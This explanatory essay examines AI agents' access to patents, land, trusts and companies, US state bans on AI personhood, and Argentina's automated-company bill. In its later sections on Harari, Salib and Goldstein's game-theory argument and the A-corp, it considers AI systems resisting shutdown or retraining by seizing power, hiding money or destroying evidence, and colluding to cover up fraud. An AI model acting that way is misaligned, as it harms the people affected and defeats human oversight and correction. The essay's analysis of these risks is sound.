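The Act defines an inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, gave "deviser" its ordinary meaning, a person who devises something. The rest of the Act supported this reading. For example, it gives inventors a right to be named on the patent and requires applicants to identify "the person or persons" they believe to be the inventors. He concluded that an inventor must be a human being, so a company cannot be one either.

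That left Thaler's claim to the patents as DABUS's owner. The Act limits patents to three groups:

- the inventor
- someone who was already entitled to the invention when the inventor made it, such as the inventor's employer
- anyone who has taken over the rights of a person in the first two groups.

The Act then adds "and to no other person". A company cannot invent anything, but as an employer it can own a patent because its claim derives from a human employee. Thaler could not claim in this way because he relied on a machine, which is not an inventor under the Act.

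Thaler's lawyers argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned the machine that produced them. They relied on an old doctrine called accession, under which the farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. The court replied that accession concerns physical things that come from other physical things. An idea for a food container is not physical, and the judges saw no principled reason to extend the doctrine to it.

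Thaler had therefore failed to name an inventor or explain how he had acquired the right to a patent, and the Act treats such an application as withdrawn. One Court of Appeal judge, Colin Birss, had agreed that DABUS was not an inventor but would have let the applications proceed. In his view, Thaler had honestly stated who he thought had devised the inventions, and the office had no duty to judge whether his claim was sound. The Supreme Court agreed that the office does not investigate plausible statements, but held that it can reject one that is plainly wrong in law.

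The DABUS decision goes further than the rules on contracts and bank accounts because it also disadvantages the machine's human owner. Money that an AI agent earns for a principal legally belongs to the principal, but neither DABUS nor its owner could patent the invention that DABUS produced.

Thaler could probably have avoided this result by describing the facts differently. The court said that the outcome "might well have been different" if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. An applicant who wants a patent has a strong incentive to describe the facts that way, and a patent office can rarely tell how much of the thinking a person did.

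It may also be hard to challenge a British patent that falsely names a human as the inventor. Under the 1977 Act, only someone whom a court or the patent office has found to be entitled to a patent can ask for it to be revoked on the ground that it went to the wrong person. If a machine devised the invention, there may be no such person. A human willing to be named as inventor could therefore get a patent for an AI agent's invention that the agent could not get itself. However, the patent would belong to the human, and knowingly making a false statement to the patent office carries legal risks.

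An agent with no such helper could keep its invention secret and sell the details to a buyer who paid in advance, much as it can sell data or computing work. But it could not stop the buyer from passing the details on.

### Thaler's cases in other countries

American courts have reached the same result. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patents held that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being. Thaler also lost *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which he had listed a different AI system as the author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the first case in April 2023 and the second in March 2026, so both rulings stand. Since November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office has told its examiners to treat AI systems like laboratory equipment and ask whether a human conceived the invention.

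The European Patent Office also refused Thaler's applications. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the substantive requirements, so the grant is weak evidence of how a court there would rule. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a compromise in which the application named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

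### Companies and trusts that hold property for software to manage

A company can own land and patents in its own name, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Software could choose a building, negotiate the price, collect the rent and order repairs, but selling the building requires a human being. Under English law, a company normally signs a deed through two directors, a director and the company secretary, or one director before a witness, who must be physically present.

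An American company also needs a human to sign the deed and a notary to confirm who signed. Most states now allow the notary to do this by video, so a convincing fake video and a stolen identity might deceive the notary, which would be much harder in person.

A trust is the other common way to separate ownership from benefit. An ordinary trust needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, which an AI system cannot do. A purpose trust has a goal instead of a beneficiary, but English courts generally refuse to enforce one unless the purpose is charitable. There are a few old exceptions, such as trusts to look after a particular animal or grave.

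Many American states are more permissive. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose to run for up to 21 years. Delaware and some other states set no time limit. Business owners already use these trusts. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all of the company's voting shares into a purpose trust meant to preserve its values.

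Someone might use the same form of trust to keep an AI system running. Suppose a donor gives a trustee a small data centre and $2 million "to maintain and operate" a particular system. The system could help manage the building, but the trustee would own the building and sign every lease and sale. A person appointed by the trust document or the court could sue the trustee for neglecting the purpose. Under the model law, if a court decides that the trust has more money than its purpose needs, the surplus generally goes back to the donor or the donor's heirs.

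The donor could instruct the trustee to follow the system's advice. US laws on directed trusts let an outside adviser give a trustee orders, but they generally require the adviser to be a person. A trustee who treated the system's output as binding might also breach the duty to act prudently by following obviously bad advice.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who signs a sale | Who else can intervene |
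|---|---|---|---|
| A person lends their name | That person | That person | Their creditors, and their heirs after death |
| Company | The company | A director or other authorised human | Its owners, who can replace the managers, and its creditors |
| Ordinary trust | The trustee | The trustee | The beneficiaries, through a court |
| Purpose trust | The trustee | The trustee | The person appointed to enforce it, or a court |

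In each arrangement, a court can give orders to a person. English courts and American federal courts can also have land transferred without a password or the owner's cooperation. If a director or trustee refuses to sign a deed, an English court can name someone else to sign it. An American federal court can do the same, or transfer the title by the judgment itself if the land is in its district.

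### Why land is harder to hold than money

A court may order an AI agent to hand over cryptocurrency but be unable to move the coins itself if no one else can access the agent's key. Land is easier to recover because changing the register is enough to change the owner, and the sheriff can remove any occupants. Even if an agent controls a building's locks, cameras and heating, the titleholder can call a locksmith and cut off the power.

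Land also can't be moved, whereas an agent can send cryptocurrency abroad in seconds or spread it over a thousand addresses. Tax authorities, inspectors and neighbours with complaints know where to find a building. If nobody pays the property tax, an American county can eventually take or sell the property. English land doesn't stay without an owner for long either. When a company dissolves, for example, any land it still owns usually passes to the Crown.

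RealT sold blockchain tokens representing shares in companies that owned rented houses in Detroit, which let investors around the world collect rent in cryptocurrency. In July 2025 the city sued RealT, its founders and many related companies over the poor condition of more than 400 properties. The token holders might have been hard to find, but the city knew where the houses were and whose names were on the property records.

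Resale is also difficult, because a careful house buyer has someone check the register or search decades of deeds, whereas a shopkeeper does not normally ask where a coin has been. A title defect that caused no trouble when the agent moved its servers in could make the building impossible to sell at a normal price.

These obstacles make land one of the hardest assets for an AI agent to hold without a person's help. They matter less because an agent rarely needs to own land to use it. Many data centres rent out space for other people's servers by the month, and a lease of seven years or less is usually not entered on the English register. A landlord who receives each month's rent in advance may not ask who is paying, and the agent can keep its servers there until the landlord wants the space back.

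## US state laws that deny legal personhood to AI

The rules on bank accounts, land and patents exclude AI agents by requiring a person, though legislators wrote most of them without thinking about AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed laws that explicitly deny AI personhood. Legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. Ohio's House Bill 469 is one of the most detailed.

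### The four laws in force

The early laws had little to do with AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that Tammy Nichols, the Idaho representative who proposed the first one, had heard from the farming industry that legal rights for animals could hurt its business. She also warned colleagues about a Texas brothel that she said had planned to give its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have covered humans and companies. A second version added the word "nonhuman" and a sentence protecting companies.

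Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, objected mainly to environmentalists who used legal personhood as a "weapon". His law lists 11 kinds of thing that cannot be legal persons, including weather and astronomical objects. Only Tennessee's law deals solely with AI and other machines.

| State | Signed | Operative words | House and Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 31 March 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | 50–17 and 30–5 |
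| North Dakota | April 2023 | "Person" does "not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" | 85–5 and 47–0 |
| Utah | 20 March 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | 58–11 and 19–6 |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" | 93–2 and 26–6 |

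Idaho and Utah ban legal personhood for AI. Utah's law applies to courts, government agencies, local governments and the legislature. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", such as a company.

North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed the general definition of "person" in their state codes to exclude AI. An early draft of North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) would also have denied personhood to new corporations. Tennessee's law is Public Chapter 781, according to the legislation-tracking website FastDemocracy.

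No state appears to have passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2025. Oklahoma's House passed a bill to do so by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Cody Maynard, the bill's sponsor, may bring back some of his AI proposals.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. Its definition of AI includes software that follows fixed rules, if the software can imitate human problem-solving. The bill would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood and marriage. The declaration has little bearing on whether AI can own property, since companies can own property without being sentient.

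The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains two clauses that matter more to an AI agent in business:

- Roles: an AI system could not serve as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company, partnership or other legal entity. An attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect.
- Property: the law would not recognise an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to anything, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets.

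The bill would assign property associated with an AI system to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". This would help with some questions that present law leaves open. For example, someone who launches an agent, abandons it and later learns that it has earned $50,000 in cryptocurrency would probably own the money. But the bill has no rule for choosing between the developer, deployer and operator when they are different companies.

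The bill first assigns responsibility for harm to the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI". If a landlord's AI agent turned off the heating in an empty flat and the pipes burst, the landlord would be responsible for the damage to the flat below, apparently even if the instructions had been sensible. The developer could also be liable if a design defect had caused the mistake. The victim could not sue the agent, because the bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable.

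The bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer might count as an owner and be responsible for much more than defects. Another clause could make owners negligent if they fail to supervise a system properly, which adds little if they are already responsible for all harm. Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

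Owners and developers would have to prioritize safety and report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage. They could not avoid liability merely by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

The bill also deals with companies set up to avoid paying. Courts can sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Under House Bill 469, a victim could reach a parent company or other key stakeholder by proving one of three things:

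1. Someone deliberately gave the AI company too little money to pay for the damage it might cause.
2. Someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
3. The parent or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield.

A victim who relied on the company's lack of money would have to prove that it was deliberate.

The bill had three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, the Alliance for Secure AI supported it and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it. Claggett chairs the committee, but the bill was still there in August 2026. Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. Bills lapse when Ohio's two-year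 legislative session ends, so if this one doesn't pass, Claggett would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

### Kentucky's proposal

In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the bill would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. For example, someone who used an AI agent to commit fraud could not escape liability by blaming the agent.

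Liebman found that Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162 to 5 for their states' laws denying AI legal personhood, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against. The laws also denied personhood to animals and nature, which may explain much of the Democratic opposition.

### What the laws change

AI systems already lacked legal personhood in all four states, so the laws have little immediate effect. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person. American judges develop parts of the law through their decisions, and without a statute one might someday decide that an AI system could own property or be sued.

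Courts were unlikely to grant AI legal personhood even without these laws. In 2022, New York's highest court refused to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a legal person. Liebman notes that courts in such cases have repeatedly left the question to legislatures, and argues that courts should stop doing so.

The argument about judges fits Utah's law best, because that law expressly restricts courts. Idaho's ban does not mention judges, but it appears among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit. North Dakota's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", according to the state code on Counsel Stack, and Liebman observes that it does not prohibit anyone from granting personhood. A North Dakota judge could in theory still recognise an AI system as a legal person under judge-made law, though the definition would be a strong argument against doing so.

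No state law can stop Congress from giving AI some legal status under federal law. A state legislature can also repeal its own ban. Utah's law purports to restrict the legislature, but one legislature generally cannot prevent a later one from passing an ordinary statute.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing in part that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide.

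### A company that software runs and a human owns

None of the four laws clearly prevents a company's owner from letting an AI agent make every company decision, because the legal person is the company, not the agent.

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) section protects companies and other entities that state law recognised "prior to July 1, 2022". If that date applied to individual companies, one that Ana formed in 2026 would not be protected. A court would more likely apply it to types of entity, since otherwise every new Idaho company would have to rely on not being an "inanimate object" to keep its personhood. Even without the protection, the ban applies to AI and not to companies that use it.

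Utah's law has no such exception, but it does not list companies among the things that cannot be persons, and its definition implies that some persons are not individuals. North Dakota's code counts companies as persons. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as filed, also counted companies as persons, in the sentence before the one that excluded AI.

Forrest doubts that Idaho's protection for companies is "ironclad" against an AI acting through a company in this way. Caravello thinks Ohio's ban on AI managers directly targets the problem, because a human would still have to hold the office. But Ana could appoint herself manager and approve whatever the agent proposed. The words "similar role" might let a court look at who really ran the company, but the bill would only cancel the agent's appointment, not dissolve the company or fine Ana. The ban would change little for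 an Ohio LLC such as Aineko, since state law already requires a manager to be a person.

### Companies from other states

A business can choose where to incorporate, so a strict state law may achieve little if other states are more permissive. American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, including who may manage it. The model LLC statute that Utah and many other states follow bars officials from refusing to register an outside company merely because its home state's company law differs. North Dakota's definition of an organisation expressly includes "foreign" companies, meaning those from other states as well as other countries.

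A legislature could change its registration rules. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that companies are not citizens with a constitutional right to do business in every state. However, states cannot use registration rules to block interstate trade. In 1974 the Court held that Mississippi had to let a Tennessee company that had not registered there enforce a contract to buy a local farmer's cotton. A state could therefore probably keep an AI-run company from opening a local branch, but not from trading with residents across the state line.

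Ohio's House Bill 469 could conflict directly with other states' laws because its ban on AI managers has no exception for companies formed outside Ohio. If Delaware let an AI agent manage a company, Ohio would treat the appointment as void even though it was valid in Delaware.

If one state made an AI system a legal person in its own right, other states would have more freedom to reject that status. The US Constitution requires states to respect one another's laws and court judgments, but the duty is much stricter for judgments. A Utah court could probably refuse to let such a system sue as a person, but might still have to enforce a $10,000 judgment that the system had already won in its home state.

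### The case for and against a ban

Most sponsors want to keep people responsible for what AI does. Maynard said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" if it is not a person. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, said that if a self-driving car were a legal person, someone it injured might be unable to hold its manufacturer liable.

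Companies do not have this defence now, and Air Canada lost when it tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot. They would gain it only if a court or legislature made AI a legal person without keeping its maker liable. The enacted bans guard against that, but none of them sets out who must pay for an accident. The essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* similarly argues that existing law can hold several parties responsible and that a blanket ban does not make companies more accountable.

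Some sponsors had other reasons. Claggett has cited the Christian belief that God made only humans in his image. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mentioned companies that had appointed AI chief executives. Their law forbids such appointments only where another Tennessee statute requires the officer to be a person.

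Critics reply that a ban may rule out useful ways to hold AI accountable. AI Frontiers describes an autonomous agent that harms someone when no human has been negligent. The victim might then recover nothing, but a court could take money from the agent if it owned assets. Utah's law would prevent that because it denies AI a person's obligations as well as rights.

In this example, Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible, apparently without proof of negligence, so the victim would have someone to sue. The victim could recover damages if the owner is identifiable and can pay. The critics' argument is stronger when the agent's owner has disappeared.

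AI Frontiers accepts that a powerful AI system might use legal rights to gain wealth and influence at everyone else's expense. It suggests narrower bans, such as on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts, which would leave room to experiment with limited forms of liability.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. It proposes that bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

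The lack of an expiry date may matter less than the critics suggest. A legislature that wanted to make some AI systems legal persons would have to write rules on registration, insurance and liability anyway, and could repeal the ban in the same bill. The greater obstacle is political, since few legislators are likely to campaign for AI personhood after votes like Oklahoma's 94 to 2. An expiry date would force them to vote again, but they could renew the ban.

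## Argentina's automated companies and the proposal for AI-run corporations

Argentina's government has taken the opposite course from Idaho and Utah. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law and allow AI agents to run companies. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the bill as part of a plan to attract technology investors, along with low corporate taxes and a promise not to regulate AI itself. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, is the main figure behind it.

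El Cronista explains that Argentine law does not currently allow a company without persons, meaning human beings or other companies that human beings represent. The bill would loosen this rule for one new kind of company and largely keep it for another.

### The automated company

*Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes a bill that would let a company do business entirely through AI agents or other autonomous software, without employees. Such a company would have to include the word "Automated" in its name.

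Companies without employees are common. Many exist only to own shares or a building, and their directors do the little work there is. The bill's original text was unusual because it let software make a company's management decisions without specifying that any human had to be responsible for them.

The Next Web reports that human shareholders would be optional and that AI agents could own an automated company. Marval describes the agents only as running the business. A company can exist without human shareholders if another company owns it, and the bill would let one single-member company own another, though someone would still have to form the first company in the chain.

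Other parts of the bill would make any company easier to form and run, including one that an AI agent directs:

- Founders could sign the papers electronically.
- A company that did not state its purpose could carry on any lawful activity.
- The company's bylaws could send internal disputes to private arbitration and choose foreign law to govern them.
- Public registries could not issue rules that restrict or add conditions to the new law.

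The last point could prevent a registry that became suspicious of automated companies from demanding more information about who controls them. The registries also raise a constitutional issue, because Argentina's provinces keep the powers they have not given to the national government. The Senado de Corrientes, the upper house of one province, called for respect for those powers in its *Resolución Nº 14* and listed six articles of the bill, including the one on registering new companies.

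### The decentralised company and its humans

The bill's other new form is for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which Wyoming already allows to register. The Argentine version would issue its shares as digital tokens, and its program, which the bill calls a protocol, could carry out decisions automatically. But the draft gave humans several roles from the start.

| Role | What the person does | What the person is liable for |
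|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Signs the founding document and organises the company | Obligations taken on while forming the company, without limit |
| Administrator | Manages the company and signs for it | Harm from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breach of the law, the bylaws or valid instructions |
| Compliance officer | Makes sure the company follows anti-money-laundering rules, where these apply | Depends on those rules |

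Once the company is properly registered, outsiders can no longer pursue the promoter for what happened during its formation, so The Next Web's description of the promoter as a human "on the hook" for the company's debts applies only until then. If a promoter signs a $50,000 server contract for a company that never gets registered, the promoter owes the $50,000. If the company is registered and its program loses $5 million of customers' money a year later, the customers have a claim against the company's assets, and against an administrator only if that person did something wrong.

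The company would also have to identify its token holders. An AI agent therefore could not become a member under its own name, and an anonymous group could not use this type of company to stay anonymous. The company would have to dissolve if someone changed the program so that it no longer identified token holders, if the program permanently stopped working, or if the company permanently lost access to it.

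Officials could ask how the program works, but they would need a court order to see parts protected as trade secrets. This could slow an investigation, because the most important part of an AI-run business may be the part its developers most want to keep secret.

### The retreat in August 2026

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that he said there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, lists the objections as liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs.

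Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes a heated argument between Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, and Ricardo Nissen, a critic of the bill. The article calls the automated company one of the bill's most disputed parts.

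A week later, Bullrich conceded that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that she told the committee on 19 August she wanted "concrete, physical, human" control, so that someone would be responsible if one of these companies caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes this as the main change to the bill.

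iProfesional presents the change as a new limit on DAOs, but the draft already required a DAO's administrators to be human. The change matters more for the automated company, which had no such requirement.

Bullrich promised human control, but she also said that the management body should include at least one *persona jurídica* with the skill to control automated systems. In Argentine law, this term normally means an entity such as a company. If the final text lets an entity fill the role, a specialist firm might be the responsible person for 500 automated companies and check very little. One automated company might even supervise another, unless the law forbids it. Requiring a human being in the role would prevent this.

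A separate, stricter bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also permit automated companies and DAOs, but would require each to have at least one identifiable human who lives in Argentina and is responsible for it. A court could then order that person to appear.

On 29 August, Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the governing bloc was negotiating changes to the government's bill to win votes. Several of Sturzenegger's other proposals had run into trouble by then. The full Senate was not expected to vote on the bill before the second week of September, and neither chamber is known to have passed it by early December 2026.

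### Harari and Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised the plan in June, and President Javier Milei answered on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). The title is slightly misleading, because the bill would not make software a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, and the disagreement is over whether a company should remain one when no human runs it.

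Harari first argues that an AI would behave recklessly because, unlike a human executive, it cannot go to prison for breaking the law. Milei replies that this contradicts Harari's claim that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. If so, Milei says, an AI has more to lose than a human executive and will probably be more careful to obey the law.

Both of Harari's claims could be true. An AI that would do anything to keep its company solvent has a reason to avoid lawsuits, but also to destroy evidence or hide money when it expects to lose one. If the company is already close to bankruptcy, a risky or illegal gamble may be its best chance of survival. Human managers in that position sometimes gamble too, but they know they may be prosecuted.

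Bankruptcy is also probably not like death for an AI. When a company fails, its creditors get its assets, but the AI model that ran it may still exist on another computer and can run another company the next day. Whether the model tries to avoid bankruptcy depends on how its developers trained it. There is therefore little evidence for Milei's confidence that AI-run firms will be more cautious than human-run ones, or for Harari's expectation that they will be reckless.

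Milei points out that human managers cheat too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at the American energy company Enron. This example helps Harari more than Milei. Fining Enron would have achieved little because it went bankrupt, but a court sent its former chief executive to prison. Milei says an automated company would face the same penalties as a company whose human managers did wrong. An automated company could be fined or dissolved, but it may have no manager to imprison.

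Milei's best argument is that if AI-run businesses are especially risky, their victims need a fund they can claim against even more, and a company provides one. He would rather have a claim against a company that cheated him than no protection at all.

If Ana uses an AI agent to run a business in her own name and it cheats a customer, the customer can usually sue Ana and collect from everything she owns. If she first puts the agent in a company with $1,000, the customer can normally collect only the $1,000. The company helps the customer only if nobody like Ana can be found. Milei's bill does not mainly concern such abandoned agents, because someone has to form the company.

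The size of the fund also matters, as it would for Delaware's proposed AI company. According to Deloitte's *Doing business in Argentina* (2023), an Argentine limited liability company has no fixed minimum capital, although its capital should be adequate for its purpose. Compulsory insurance would make Milei's argument much stronger.

He also reminds Harari that Harari's book *Sapiens* praises limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. Limited liability lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, which has helped companies raise money for projects such as railways and factories. But it also lets owners keep the profits of a gamble while others bear part of the losses.

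AI could worsen this old problem by making companies cheap to run. Suppose Ben sets up 100 automated companies with $1,000 each. Each takes a gamble with an even chance of earning $10,000 or causing $20,000 of harm. On average, 50 companies succeed and earn Ben $500,000. The other 50 fail and cost him $50,000, so he is $450,000 better off. The victims suffer $1 million of harm and recover at most $50,000. Ben could try the same scheme with human managers, but he would have to pay 100 of them, and some might refuse or report him.

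Courts can sometimes pierce the corporate veil and make owners like Ben pay, but a victim must first discover and then prove that the companies are connected.

Milei compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city built on the ruins. Milei answered that the company could do this only because the Dutch state had given it the power to wage war, govern territory and sign treaties. An Argentine automated company would have none of these powers, and a court could dissolve it.

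Milei is right about the legal difference, but a rich company can gain influence without an army by funding politicians or becoming the only supplier of something important. He expects competition to prevent this, because AI makes it easier to start a business and should lead to more and smaller firms. That may happen in translation or bookkeeping, but it is less likely in businesses where the company that can afford the most computing power wins.

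Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari, arguing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web. His argument is stronger against giving rights to AI systems for their own sake than against the bill, which gives the rights to a company.

### Could property make AI systems safer?

Milei thinks an AI would behave well if it had something to lose. Peter Salib, an American law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, developed a more careful version of this idea in their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that future AI systems that can make long-term plans, and whose goals conflict with human goals, should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They propose these rights for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare.

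Salib and Goldstein use game theory, the mathematics of situations where each side's best choice depends on the other's. Humans can shut an AI system down or retrain it to have different goals. A sufficiently capable AI system might try to prevent this by taking power from humans, so each side has a reason to act first.

The following numbers illustrate the problem. Each cell shows the humans' performance first, then the AI's.

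| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves humans alone, the humans get 4 by attacking and only 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by doing nothing. The humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of the AI. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side attacks and gets 1, although each would have got 3 from peace.

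Now suppose the two sides can trade, and trade is worth 2 to each as long as neither attacks. Peace is then worth 5 to each side, while a surprise attack is still worth only 4. If each expects the other to keep the peace, neither has a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein compare this to countries that avoid war because they would lose too much trade.

Trade requires legal rights because people rarely deliver goods to someone who can refuse to pay. If an AI system designs a drug in exchange for computing time, a contract that a court will enforce assures it that the buyer will not take the design and cancel the computing time. The system also needs property rights, since what it receives is worthless if anyone can take it back. A simple ban on cruelty to AI systems would do much less, because it would give neither side anything to trade.

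The argument has several weaknesses. Even in the example with trade, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 rather than 0. Rights make peace possible but do not create trust, and an AI system might reasonably doubt that people would respect its property, because the legislature that granted the rights could repeal them.

The gains from trade may also shrink as AI improves. A very powerful AI system that would gain 10 from a surprise attack will not be deterred by the prospect of losing trade worth 2. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well, as when a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But the surgeon cannot take the typist's house, whereas a powerful AI system might be able to take the land and electricity that people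 use, and might find them more valuable than people's work.

Property might also help an AI system become that powerful. A system that earns money honestly for ten years could buy data centres, hire people and pay lobbyists. A government could limit what AI systems may own, but strict limits would reduce the benefit meant to keep the systems peaceful.

Finally, the argument applies only to AI systems that have lasting goals and can weigh the consequences of their actions. If people can reliably control a system, they don't need to offer it property as an incentive to behave well, and the new rights would create risks without much benefit.

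### The A-corp

A contract with an AI system also raises the question of who the other party is. One model may run as 10,000 copies at once, and a single AI agent may combine models from different companies. If one copy borrows money and then shuts down, it is unclear which of the others, if any, should repay the loan.

Salib and Goldstein took up this question with Yonathan Arbel, another law professor, in *How to Count AIs*. They distinguish two problems:

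- Thin identity: connecting an AI's action to a human being. If an agent sends fraudulent invoices, investigators need to find whoever is using it.
- Thick identity: telling one AI agent from another, so that the law can affect the one that caused the harm. This matters when the human behind an agent cannot fully control it.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property such as money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The A-corp is the registered company in their plan to let merchants trace payments through cryptographic keys.

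That plan deals with thin identity. It resembles the "know your agent" checks that payment companies are developing, except that the credential links to a company with its own assets.

The proposal would address thick identity by letting AI systems sort themselves into groups, so the law would not have to decide which copies of a model count as the same agent. The systems that run an A-corp depend on its money and computing power, and they can lose both if one of them does something illegal. They therefore have a reason to share the keys only with systems that have compatible goals, and to watch one another. A court could fine the A-corp without knowing which copy was to blame.

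For example, suppose an A-corp uses 40 agents to sell insurance, and one starts lying to customers. The customers sue and win $2 million. If the A-corp has to give up half its servers to pay, the other 39 agents have less computing power to pursue their goals. They may then check a new agent's record before giving it a key.

This works only if the agents care about the A-corp's resources and can recognise dishonest agents among them. Agents with the same goals might also cover up one another's fraud instead of reporting it.

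Human ownership is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's earlier argument. If an owner can withdraw the A-corp's money at will, the AI systems have little to lose in a lawsuit and little reason to value the arrangement. If the owner cannot withdraw it, the systems come close to owning it. The rules on dividends and dissolution would therefore matter as much as the register.

An A-corp would also do little about agents that never register, unless registration were compulsory or banks, shops and cloud providers refused to serve unregistered agents. As with any company register, a person could be paid to put their name on the registration.

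Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has proposed a registry with three tiers. A tiered registry can keep registration requirements in proportion to risk. Someone whose agent orders groceries should not need to file the same papers as a firm whose agents manage $100 million. But the authorities would have to notice when an agent moved from one kind of work to the other. A registry also does not by itself ensure that victims are compensated, just as a car registry helps the police find a driver but an injured pedestrian still depends on the driver's insurance.

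### Would other countries have to accept an AI-run company?

If Argentina passed its original bill, an automated company might be valid there but still have difficulty doing business elsewhere. Countries generally recognise one another's companies, but mostly as a courtesy and with exceptions.

In 1991 the English Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple in southern India sue for the return of a stolen bronze statue. Indian law treated the temple as a legal person, and the court accepted this even though English law would not have done so. The case suggests that an English court might let an Argentine automated company sue. However, a human acted for the temple, and a court may be more reluctant to accept a party that has no human to give evidence or obey court orders.

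Other countries look at where a company's managers work. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a partnership, which can make the owners liable for its debts. It is hard to say where an AI-run company is managed. A court might choose the place where its human owner lives, and could then refuse to treat a company registered in Argentina as Argentine if its owner lives in Munich.

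Argentina has a similar rule. Deloitte explains that a foreign company with its headquarters or main business in Argentina counts as a local company and must register as one. An American who formed an AI-run company in Delaware and ran it from Buenos Aires would therefore have to satisfy Argentine law as well.

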